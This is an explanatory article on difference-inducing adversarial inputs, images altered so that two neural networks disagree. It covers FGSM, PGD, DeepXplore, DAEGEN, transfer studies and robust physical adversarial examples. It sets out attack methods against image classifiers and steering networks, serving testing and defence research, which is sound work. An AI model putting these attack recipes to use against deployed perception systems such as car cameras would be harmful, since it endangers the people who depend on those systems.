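# Difference-inducing adversarial inputs: when two neural networks disagree on the same input

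## What is an adversarial example, and why compare two networks?

A difference-inducing adversarial input is a slightly altered input, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels, to which two neural networks built for the same task give different outputs. A neural network is a program that computes its output using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, flag malicious files and steer cars. Nobody can tell from the weights what a network will do with a new input, so engineers have to find out by testing. The search for difference-inducing inputs combines research on adversarial examples, which took off in 2013, with differential testing, which software engineers were already using on compilers in the 1990s.

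### Outputs, boundaries and small alterations

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed number of classes. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It then computes a number between 0 and 1 for every class. These numbers add up to 1, so engineers can treat them as probabilities. A classifier for handwritten digits might give 0.90 to "3", 0.07 to "8" and spread the remaining 0.03 over the other eight digits. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability as its label. Two classifiers can therefore choose the same label while assigning quite different probabilities to the classes.

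An image is a list of numbers, so every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A classifier divides that space into labeled regions. The decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and their labels tie for the highest probability. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change to get a different label.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would make the network choose that label. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered image that people could hardly tell from the original but that the network misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples. Random changes were much less effective. In their experiments on handwritten digits, noise strong enough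 to make the digits hardly readable (a standard deviation of 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1) still left about half of them correctly classified, while purpose-made changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The alteration needs a stated limit, or the searcher could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its limit on how computers store images. Digital images often use only 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier's output shouldn't depend on changes too small to be stored, so the paper caps the change to each pixel value at a small number, ε.

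They traced the large effect of such small changes to the way the changes add up across inputs. Suppose that part of a network multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Larger images have a larger *n*, while the cap ε stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with ε = 0.007 the sum shifts by more than 1,000 times the average size of a weight.

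This reasoning gave them a fast recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here η is the alteration and *J* is the cost, which grows as the output of a network with weights θ, on the image *x*, moves away from the correct label *y*. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the cost, and the method changes every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.007, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the two images, and the alteration is unnoticeable. People can still read handwritten digits altered with a much larger ε of 0.25, but one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%.

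The recipe requires computing the gradient, which takes access to the weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the network, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs. Whether the outputs are probabilities or only the chosen label, they are enough to find adversarial examples, and according to NIST recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute network, use its gradients to compute adversarial examples, and try them on the target. This often works because an adversarial example made for one network frequently fools another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. An engineer who tests a network bought from a supplier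 is in much the same position as a black-box attacker.

### The missing label

We can call a network's answer to an adversarial example an error only if we know the correct answer. The search starts from an unaltered image, called the seed input, that has a correct label, and changes it so little that the label still applies. If the seed has no label or the change is too large, the tester can't tell from the method alone whether the network is wrong. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) criticized adversarial examples as a testing tool because the tester must either keep the changes invisibly small or have people check the results.

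Software engineers call this difficulty the test oracle problem, where the oracle is whatever the tester uses to determine which output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the problem as distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and they describe it as a bottleneck in automating tests. The problem is serious for neural networks. A network's makers have labels for the data they collected, but *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) points out that inputs arrive without labels once the network is in operation. Paying people to label more data is only a partial solution. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that detects malicious programs. Even a security professional has trouble classifying a program without running it, and running each one under observation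 in an isolated environment is slow.

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, faced the same shortage with C compilers, which translate programs written in the C language into machine instructions. A computer can generate millions of random C programs to test a compiler, but no one knows in advance what each should print. Checking that a result hasn't changed since the last run helps only if the earlier result was correct. McKeeman therefore gave each test program to several compilers. If every compiled version ran to completion and the printed results differed, the system saved the test for a person to examine; if the results matched, it discarded the test. The method uses computer time to save human effort, and very few tests produce different results when the compilers are of decent quality, so a person has few to examine.

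A difference was only a possible bug, because the C standard leaves some constructs to the compiler's discretion, so two results can differ and both be correct. McKeeman therefore regenerated each suspicious test with built-in checks and discarded those that strayed outside the standard. Comparison can also miss bugs. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) repeats an old warning from software engineering that several implementations can contain the same error, in which case comparing their results doesn't reveal it.

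Pei and colleagues applied the technique to neural networks. They reasoned that if one company's self-driving car turns left where the others turn right, one of them is likely to be wrong, and no one has to label the scene to find that out. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists this cross-referencing as one of the popular kinds of oracle for machine learning. More recently, *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates its generated tests on both single networks and pairs, and for the pairs it records which two outputs conflicted. When two compilers disagree, people can consult the C standard, but no similar document defines what counts as a cat or which of several safe steering angles is right. People therefore still have to judge which network is right, though only for the inputs on which the two differ.

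### Where the second network comes from

The tested network is the one whose behaviour is in question, usually the one that is or will be in use, and the reference network is the one it is compared with. In the simplest case, the reference is a separately trained network for the same task. Pei and colleagues used three such networks, each with a different design, for each of five datasets. Their three networks for classifying digits had 52, 148 and 268 neurons (computing units) and correctly labelled 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96% of the 10,000 test images. The smallest network made about 167 errors and the largest about 104, so despite their similar scores, the two must have given different labels to at least 63 unaltered images.

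The reference can also be another version of the tested network. Engineers often shrink a network before they put it on a phone or in a car. Quantization stores and computes the network's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to the output. The original network then serves as the reference for the compressed copy. When a network is updated, the previous version can also be the reference. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that engineers at Google similarly run two versions of ordinary software on the same input.

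Even networks with identical weights can produce different outputs for the same input if they run on different hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. McKeeman found such rounding differences uninteresting when he compared compilers, so he had the test programs print only a few significant digits. There is no equally simple fix for classifiers, because a tiny difference in a probability can change the label of an input that lies almost exactly on the decision boundary.

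A tester who has no second network can make one. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) describes training a surrogate on data sampled from the tested network, which is also how an attacker obtains a substitute. The paper also calls ready-made public networks "surrogates", but those are trained separately and not to imitate another network.

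The meaning of a difference between two networks' outputs depends on which networks are compared. A compressed copy is supposed to reproduce its original, so any difference is a failure to do that, even where the copy is right and the original wrong. Two separately trained networks are each supposed only to be correct, so if the input has a single correct label, a difference proves that at least one of them is wrong. Differences between an updated network and its old version are harder to interpret, because the update's makers want the outputs to differ wherever the old version was wrong.

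### From DeepXplore to DAEGEN

The term "difference-inducing inputs" comes from DeepXplore, a testing tool by Pei and colleagues. They explain it with two networks, trained independently on different data, that classify pictures as cars or faces. Both correctly label a photograph of a red car. DeepXplore then uses the networks' gradients to alter the picture until one network labels it "face" while the other still labels it "car". The altered picture now lies between the two networks' decision boundaries. The alterations need not be tiny. DeepXplore may darken or brighten the whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or scatter small black patches over it like dirt on a lens. In one of their driving examples, a network correctly steers left on a road image but steers right, into the guardrail, on a darker version of the same image.

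Three years later Matos Júnior and colleagues used the term "difference-inducing adversarial examples" and credited it to the DeepXplore paper. The word "adversarial" adds a limit on how much the input may be altered. Their method, DAEGEN, changes one pixel at a time and needs only the outputs of the two networks. It searches for an image that stays close to the seed but makes those outputs differ widely. They measure closeness by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), but their pictures show that this distance only roughly matches what people notice. Changes to a small handwritten digit are obvious at a distance of 10, while changes to a larger photograph of a duck are much less visible at distances several times as great.

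The leading example from Matos Júnior and colleagues is a network that takes a picture from a car's front camera and outputs a correction to the steering angle. On the seed image, the tested network and the reference network agree to two decimals, at 0.19 to the right. On a nearly identical image, their outputs differ by 0.21, and the tested network would send the car almost straight ahead while the reference network would steer it to the right. They give the unit as degrees, but a fifth of a degree would hardly matter to a driver, and 0.21 radians, about 12 degrees, fits their description of the two paths much better.

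Unlike labels, the steering angles from two networks will almost never match exactly. Even the seed outputs in this example were equal only after rounding. Comparing steering networks therefore requires a tolerance, and two angles count as different only if the gap between them exceeds it.

The pair of images doesn't show which network is right about the road. For Matos Júnior and colleagues, that hardly matters: "Regardless of which network is incorrect, there exists a problem." They also claimed that inputs that make two networks disagree pose an actual risk, whereas the safety risk of adversarial examples in general is arguable.

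## How does a difference-inducing input differ from an ordinary adversarial example?

A tester needs one network and the correct answer to call an altered input an adversarial example, but needs two networks and no correct answer to call it difference-inducing. Matos Júnior and colleagues describe difference-inducing inputs as a special kind of adversarial example, which is therefore true only in a loose sense. Most attacks in the literature target a single network. Published figures for the share of the resulting inputs that also cause a disagreement with a second network range from about 0.2% to 77%.

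### Three definitions of disagreement

The simplest definition compares labels. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, use it to compare image classifiers with their compressed copies. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of probabilities that the tested network computes for an input *x*, and *g*(*x*) the list from the reference network. The networks disagree on *x* if

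$$\arg\max f(x) \neq \arg\max g(x)$$

where arg max picks out the class with the highest probability. This is label disagreement, and it ignores how far apart the probabilities are. If one network gives a digit 0.51 for "3" and 0.49 for "8", and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51, they disagree, although their outputs are almost equal.

Label disagreement doesn't require a seed. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, look for it in images that they produce with a generative network, a program that makes new images resembling its training data, so there is no original to stay close to. An adversarial difference-inducing input does need a seed *x* and a limit ε. The altered input *x'* qualifies if

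$$\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max f(x') \neq \arg\max g(x')$$

The double bars stand for a distance, such as the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean distance. It makes sense to also require that the networks agree on the seed, as Tian and colleagues do, since otherwise a search can succeed without changing the seed. A disagreement on an input far from any seed is still a disagreement, but the seed's correct label may no longer apply to that input.

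Two steering networks disagree if the gap between their angles exceeds a tolerance τ:

$$|f(x') - g(x')| > \tau$$

In the steering example from Matos Júnior and colleagues, the gap of 0.21 is a disagreement if the threshold τ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3, and they don't give a value for τ. The choice of τ also affects whether a disagreement proves an error. Suppose an angle counts as correct when it lies within δ of the ideal one. Two correct angles can be up to 2δ apart, on opposite sides of the ideal, so only a gap larger than 2δ proves that at least one network is wrong. A tester who sets τ below 2δ will also collect inputs on which both angles are correct.

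### Five possible outcomes

When an altered image has exactly one correct label, two classifiers can produce five outcomes:

| Tested network | Reference network | Adversarial example for | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | neither | no |
| wrong | right | the tested network | yes |
| right | wrong | the reference network | yes |
| wrong | wrong, same label | both | no |
| wrong | wrong, different label | both | yes |

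Every disagreement in the table is an adversarial example for at least one of the two networks, and in that sense Matos Júnior and colleagues are right to call it a special kind of adversarial example. But it may not be one for the tested network. If only the reference network is wrong, the tester has found a weakness in a network that may never be used. A shared error, where both networks give the same wrong label, is an adversarial example for both but not a disagreement. A tester who sees only the two labels can't distinguish it from the case where both networks are right.

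Two networks can give different wrong labels to the same input only if there are at least three classes. If a program labels files "malicious" or "harmless", each file has only one wrong label, so two such programs that both mislabel a file give it the same label.

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) gave adversarial examples made for one network to another and recorded whether the second network made the same mistake, made a different mistake or was not fooled. This distinction makes it possible to convert transfer rates into disagreement rates. For a set of adversarial examples that fool the tested network, let *s* be the share on which the reference network makes the same mistake and *d* the share on which it makes a different one. Most papers count the transfer rate as *s* + *d*, while the disagreement rate is 1 − *s*.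 If *s* is 60% and *d* is 10%, the transfer rate is 70% and the disagreement rate is 40%, made up of the 30% of examples that don't fool the reference network and the 10% on which it makes a different mistake.

Waseda and colleagues found that two networks fooled by the same input more often make the same mistake than different ones, but that different mistakes occur even when the networks are similar, and regardless of how much the input was altered. Subtracting a transfer rate from 100% therefore gives the minimum share of inputs on which the networks disagree, and the true share is usually somewhat higher.

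### How an attack can overshoot the disagreement

A toy example shows why a successful attack can fail to produce a disagreement. Suppose each input is a single number, and a network outputs "go" if the number is above its threshold and "stop" otherwise. The correct threshold is 0.60, but the reference network has learned 0.55 and the tested network 0.50. The seed is 0.45, for which both networks correctly output "stop", and the searcher may change it by at most 0.12. The highest number the searcher can reach is 0.57, so "stop" is the right answer for every input in the search.

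As the searcher raises the number from 0.45, both networks output "stop" until it reaches 0.50. Between 0.50 and 0.55, the tested network outputs "go" while the reference still outputs "stop", so they disagree and only the tested network is wrong. Between 0.55 and 0.57, both output "go", so they agree but are both wrong.

An attack that stops at its first success ends just above 0.50, where the two networks disagree. An attack that pushes as far as it can ends at 0.57. By the usual standard this is the more convincing adversarial example, because it lies further past the tested network's boundary. But the two networks agree again at that point, so a tester who compares them will see nothing wrong. With an allowed change of only 0.09, the same attack would have ended at 0.54 and caused a disagreement. Allowing a larger change can therefore reduce the number of disagreements.

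The two networks disagree on inputs between their learned thresholds, wherever the true threshold lies. If the reference's threshold were 0.51, this band would be 0.01 wide instead of 0.05. If it were 0.50, the networks would never disagree, although both would still be wrong on every number from 0.50 to 0.57.

Transfer also depends on which network is attacked. An attack on the reference has to go beyond 0.55, where the tested network is already wrong. Every adversarial example for the reference from this seed therefore also fools the tested network, but an example for the tested network might not fool the reference. For this reason alone, the same pair of networks can have different transfer rates in each direction.

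The evidence for overshooting in real networks is mixed. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of attacks on a test for synthetic speech, cites earlier work in which adversarial examples transferred more often when the attacked network gave its wrong label a higher probability. However, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) measured transfer among separately trained versions of Inception, an image classifier, and found a different pattern. One attack that took many small steps fooled the network it targeted in more than 99% of cases, while the one-step fast gradient sign method was the least likely to do so. The paper suggests that the better a method is at fooling the network it targets, the worse its examples may transfer.

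The toy case leaves out the likely reason. Its input is a single number, so an attack can only go further along the same line. An image can be changed in a huge number of directions, and an attack with many steps has more chances to follow quirks specific to the tested network. It may then move far past that network's boundary without coming near the reference network's.

### The condition in DAEGEN's definition

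The formula with which Matos Júnior and colleagues define their search doesn't quite describe disagreement:

$$\max_{x'} \|f_1(x') - f_2(x')\|_1 \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon, \;\; \arg\max f_1(x) \neq \arg\max f_2(x')$$

In the steering example, *f*₁ is the tested network and *f*₂ the reference. The optimization maximizes the total difference between the two networks' outputs on the altered input *x'*, subject to two conditions. The first keeps *x'* close to the seed *x*. The second is meant to ensure that the networks disagree, but it compares *f*₂'s label for *x'* with *f*₁'s label for *x*, not with *f*₁'s label for *x'*.

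In the toy case, the tested network outputs "stop" on the seed, 0.45, so the condition holds wherever the reference outputs "go", which is above 0.55. An input of 0.56 meets the condition even though both networks output "go". At 0.52 the networks disagree, but the input fails the condition because the reference still outputs "stop". Within the allowed change, the condition excludes every disagreement and admits only shared errors.

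If we swap the networks, so that *f*₁ is the reference, the condition holds everywhere above 0.50, which includes all the disagreements and the shared errors. A definition of disagreement shouldn't depend on which network comes first.

When the two networks agree on the seed, the condition means only that *f*₂ has changed its label. If the seed's label was correct, the new input is an ordinary adversarial example for the reference network. Of the five outcomes, the condition excludes the one where only the tested network is wrong, which is what someone testing that network most wants to find. Maximizing the difference in outputs can steer the search away from shared errors when better candidates exist, but it can't recover inputs that the condition excludes. Changing the condition to arg max *f*₁(*x'*) ≠ arg max *f*₂(*x'*) and requiring agreement on the seed separately fixes the problem.

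This is probably an error in the notation, not the program, because the score DAEGEN computes during its search uses both networks' outputs on the altered image. The corrected formula still wouldn't cover the steering networks, which have no most probable class to compare.

### How often ordinary attacks cause disagreement

Matos Júnior and colleagues measured how often attacks on one network produce disagreements with another, even though they aren't designed to. They used two black-box attacks, Simba and Tremba, on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Starting from 100 random images, they attacked one classifier and gave the resulting images to another. The two classifiers' outputs differed for an average of 73.1% of the images with Simba and 76.9% with Tremba, across the 20 possible combinations of attacked and second classifier.

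The paper's table of average results gives the dataset as MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, but the text says ImageNet. The text must be right, because the separate results for the 20 pairs of ImageNet classifiers average to the same 73.1% and 76.9%, and the paper mentions that Simba's code can't handle the format of MNIST images.

In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) quantized three ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits and attacked the compressed copies with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. They allowed 20 steps and a change of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Before the attack, the networks classified all 3,000 seed images correctly. PGD fooled the copies on 98.4% to 98.7% of the images, but the original networks stayed right on only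 30.2% to 50.9%, depending on the design. The attack on the copy therefore also fooled the original on roughly half to two-thirds of the images.

The lowest figure by far comes from Tian and colleagues. They made adversarial examples for three compressed MNIST classifiers with the fast gradient sign method and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest effective change. On average, the original and compressed networks gave different labels to only 18.6 of 10,000 examples, or about 0.19%. Tian and colleagues call this a "preliminary exploration" and don't report the attack settings. Aghababaeyan and colleagues later cited it as a demonstration, rounded the figure to 18, and left adversarial inputs out of their own analysis because of it. The result is weak support for that decision, since the description is not detailed enough to reproduce it.

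| Source | Pair of networks | Attack | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matos Júnior and colleagues | different ImageNet designs | Simba, Tremba | any difference in output | 73.1%, 76.9% |
| Hao and colleagues | ImageNet classifier and 8-bit copy | PGD | copy wrong, original right | 30.2–50.9% |
| Tian and colleagues | MNIST classifier and compressed copy | fast gradient sign, Carlini and Wagner | different labels | 0.19% |

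The figures fall as the networks become more alike, but nearly everything else changes from row to row too, so the fall may not mean that similar networks share more adversarial examples. Simba and Tremba stopped at the first image that fooled the attacked network, which in the toy case is exactly where the networks disagree. PGD kept raising the copy's error for 20 steps. The counting rules also differ. Hao and colleagues leave out images that both networks get wrong with different labels, so the full share of disagreements in their experiment is at least as high as their figure and probably higher.

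The two studies also use different denominators. Tian and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial examples, while Matos Júnior and colleagues divide by the number of seeds, so a failed attack presumably lowers their figure just as a shared error does. Their seeds were a random sample, and some pairs of networks may have disagreed on a few of them before they were altered. The datasets matter too. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among 1,000 classes and MNIST classifiers among ten, so two MNIST classifiers have far fewer ways to make different mistakes.

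The attack settings alone could account for much of the gap between the two studies of compressed copies. If Tian and colleagues allowed large changes, most of their altered digits may have landed far beyond the decision boundaries of both networks. Two 8-bit MNIST classifiers in the same paper disagree with their originals on 5 and 9 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, so the attacks did little better than no attack. Hao and colleagues found no such collapse. With ResNet50, one of their three designs, the share levelled off at 40.8% after seven steps of PGD, whereas a simple overshoot would have made it fall with further steps.

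### Do similar networks share more adversarial examples?

Comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy, since the attack and the counting rule stay the same. Matos Júnior and colleagues used five classifiers, including VGG16 and VGG19, which have similar designs and differ mainly in having 16 and 19 layers. When Tremba attacked one of these two and the other served as the second network, their outputs differed for only 48.6% or 44.5% of the images, depending on which one was attacked. For the other 18 pairings of attacked and second network, the figure ranged from 66.1% to 90.9%. This is what we'd expect if similar networks share more of their errors.

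With Simba, the effect nearly disappears. VGG16 and VGG19 disagreed on 73.1% of Simba's examples for VGG16, in the middle of the range for the other three networks. They disagreed on 61.3% of its examples for VGG19, only slightly below the 62.8% to 64.9% for the others. Tremba searches for patterns that tend to transfer and changes the images much more, with an average Euclidean distance of 11.2 against 3.1 for Simba. The similarity between the VGG networks may matter only to attacks that exploit what networks have in common, or that change an image enough to cross both networks' decision boundaries.

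In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested 20 image classifiers to see whether the similarity between two networks is related to how often attacks transfer between them. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs internally. None of their correlation measures showed a consistent link between this score and the transfer rate. A decision tree predicted transfer accurately for black-box attacks and those of Carlini and Wagner, but success rates for most of these attacks varied by only about 3 percentage points, so a guess near the average would also have been accurate.

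Their failure to find a link is weak evidence that none exists, because the experiment contained no near-identical networks, such as a classifier and its 8-bit copy. All the similarity scores lay between 0.32 and 0.57. Klause and Bunzel also report that PGD transferred in 75% of cases when it targeted a particular wrong label and in 46% when any wrong label would do. These rates look odd, because other researchers have found the reverse.

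At the opposite extreme, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested transfer among eight models for reading ballots, including networks with quite different designs. Every pair had some transfer, but one pair's rate was only 0.6%. In that pair, almost every adversarial example that fooled one model was still classified correctly by the other, so the two disagreed. Overall, the evidence leans towards similar networks sharing more adversarial examples, but a tester can't use it to predict what proportion two networks will share from how similar they are.

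### Why adversarial examples transfer

An attack on one network causes a shared error when it transfers to the other, so the causes of transfer determine when ordinary attacks will reveal a disagreement. An early systematic study by Papernot and colleagues in 2016, summarized in the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), tested transfer between models built with the same technique and between models built with different techniques, such as neural networks and decision trees. Every kind of model was vulnerable to adversarial examples made for other models of its kind. Transfer also occurred across techniques, though neural networks resisted it somewhat better than the others.

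Liu and colleagues extended the work to large ImageNet classifiers in 2017. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they found that non-targeted examples, which can cause any wrong label, transfer far more often than targeted ones, which must cause a particular one. They also observed that the decision boundaries of different networks align closely. Matos Júnior and colleagues cite the same work to support nearly the opposite claim, that boundaries can differ drastically even when two networks were trained on the same data.

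The two readings can be reconciled. Two networks may agree closely on where the region for "dog" ends but divide the space beyond it differently. An alteration that moves an input out of the "dog" region in one network will then usually do so in the other, but one network may label the altered input "cat" and the other "frog". Both networks are then wrong but disagree, which is non-targeted transfer without targeted transfer.

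Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because the alteration lines up with the network's weights, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. As Klause and Bunzel note, Liu and colleagues found that this didn't hold for networks trained on ImageNet. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that the adversarial alterations of an image fill a connected space of about 25 dimensions, and that two networks share a significant fraction of it. They also measured the distance between the two networks' boundaries and found it small in every kind of direction they tried. In the toy case, this means that the two thresholds lie close together, and the networks disagree only on inputs that fall between them. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which adversarial examples don't transfer,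 so the boundaries aren't guaranteed to be close.

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* that the cause lies in the data. In their view, images contain "non-robust features", patterns that people can't interpret and that small alterations can change. Networks learn these patterns because they predict the label well. Two networks trained on similar data can learn the same pattern, and then an alteration that reverses it fools both. This would also explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer between networks that had no training images in common.

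In their main experiment, they altered each training image so that a network misclassified it, relabeled the image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. Yet the new network achieved useful accuracy on ordinary images with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

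Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that it depends on how one looks for adversarial examples. He trained a classifier of the ResNet18 design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ten more with the same design and data but different random starting weights. He then searched for alterations that minimize

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

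Here *L* is a network's error on the image *x* with respect to a given label. The left-hand term shrinks as the prediction of the attacked network *f* moves towards a chosen wrong label. The right-hand term, an average over the ten other networks *f*ᵢ, shrinks as their predictions move towards the correct label *y*. The aim is therefore to find an image that *f* misclassifies while the other networks classify it correctly.

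Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained ResNet18 that had not been used to find them. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time, and the new network gave the same wrong label in 52.1% of cases. His own method fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but the new network repeated the mistake in only 0.8% of cases. When the limit was on Euclidean distance instead, the new network gave the same wrong label in 82.5% of cases for PGD and 1.7% for his method.

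These networks shared their design and training data, so they were about as alike as separately trained networks can be. Yet they made the same mistake in more than half of the cases or in fewer than one in a hundred, depending only on the search. This is the best evidence against treating the figures from ordinary attacks as a property of the two networks. A low figure such as that of Tian and colleagues shows that the attack rarely found a disagreement, but it doesn't show how many existed. Nakkiran's method is effectively a search for difference-inducing inputs, with ten reference networks instead of one. However, his experiment covers only one design and one small dataset.

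He also repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on mislabelled images from ordinary PGD, with the 8/255 limit, reached 23.7% accuracy on normal images, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained on images from his own method reached only 2.5%. His images evidently carried no useful information about the classes, which is why he calls them bugs.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that the result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones a new network couldn't learn from. That seems right, and the two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) later reserved the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights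 instead of features of the data. A tester who compares two networks can detect these bugs more easily than feature-based examples, because the reference network is unlikely to have the same blind spot.

Li, Wang and colleagues later found, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), that non-robust features which help a network trained on labelled images are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They call these features shortcuts specific to one way of training. If so, a reference network trained in another way should share fewer errors with the tested network, but Li and colleagues measured how useful the features were, not how often networks disagreed.

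Whether an attack transfers also depends on what it alters. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks on an image's pixels with attacks on the numbers a classifier computes internally. The pixel attacks transferred to other classifiers, but the internal ones transferred little or not at all. Two classifiers receive the same pixels but may arrange their internal numbers differently, so a change to those numbers in one network need not have the same effect in another. A tester who can alter only the input is therefore limited to the kind of attack more likely to produce shared errors.

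Adversarial training, the standard defence, seems to make shared errors even more common. It trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image classifiers this way and found that adversarial examples made for them fooled other networks considerably more often than examples made for ordinarily trained classifiers. Adversarial training is supposed to remove a network's reliance on fragile patterns, so the patterns left to attack may be closer to those all networks use. If such a network is tested with an ordinary attack, fewer of the successful adversarial examples should therefore produce disagreements with a reference network.

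## Is the risk more real when two networks disagree?

Matos Júnior and colleagues call the risk from difference-inducing inputs actual and the risk from other adversarial examples arguable. Their only reason is that a difference-inducing input is a concrete case of two models disagreeing. They do not explain how doubtful the latter risk is, or why a disagreement should remove the doubt.

They cite two works for the doubt, and one of them, by Ilyas and colleagues, doesn't support it. The main text of that paper explains why adversarial examples exist and transfer, and it never calls their safety risk arguable. It describes them as "particularly worrisome" and warns that they will remain a problem unless training explicitly discourages networks from relying on non-robust features. The closest it comes to playing them down is calling adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon". Ilyas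 and colleagues mean that a network trained only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the patterns people can see, which has no bearing on whether anyone gets hurt. If anything, their results make the risk look worse, since a weakness that comes from useful patterns in the data is likely to appear in any network trained on them.

### Stop signs seen from a moving car

The other citation fits. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car approaching a stop sign sees it from many distances and angles, while earlier experiments had used a digital image or a close-up photograph. They tested YOLO, an object detector that finds and labels the objects in a scene instead of giving the whole picture one label. They altered cropped photographs of 100 stop signs with three attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed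 the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were so small, these distances correspond to a few metres for a real sign.

| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Method of Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, the strongest attack cut detection by more than half, but at 1.5 metres YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

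The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs from 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Distance also didn't always weaken the attacks. Lu and colleagues altered 30 more signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, and with the fast gradient sign method these worked better from further away. Recognition fell to 70% of the unaltered rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to the coarser patterns, which a camera can still pick up from a distance.

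The answer to their question came quickly. Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* reports that OpenAI responded within five days. In OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), the company agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, and showed a picture of a cat whose alteration stopped working when the picture was enlarged by 0.2%. But it also presented images that fooled a classifier at varied scales and perspectives. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a general method for making them, called Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of looking for an alteration that works on one fixed image, the method looks for one that works on average over many random transformations *t*, such as changes of size, angle and lighting:

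$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{targ}} \mid t(x'))\right]$$

Here *P* is the probability that the network gives to the chosen wrong label after the transformation, and a condition keeps *x'* close to the original. Researchers used this method to make solid objects that fooled classifiers from a realistic range of viewpoints.

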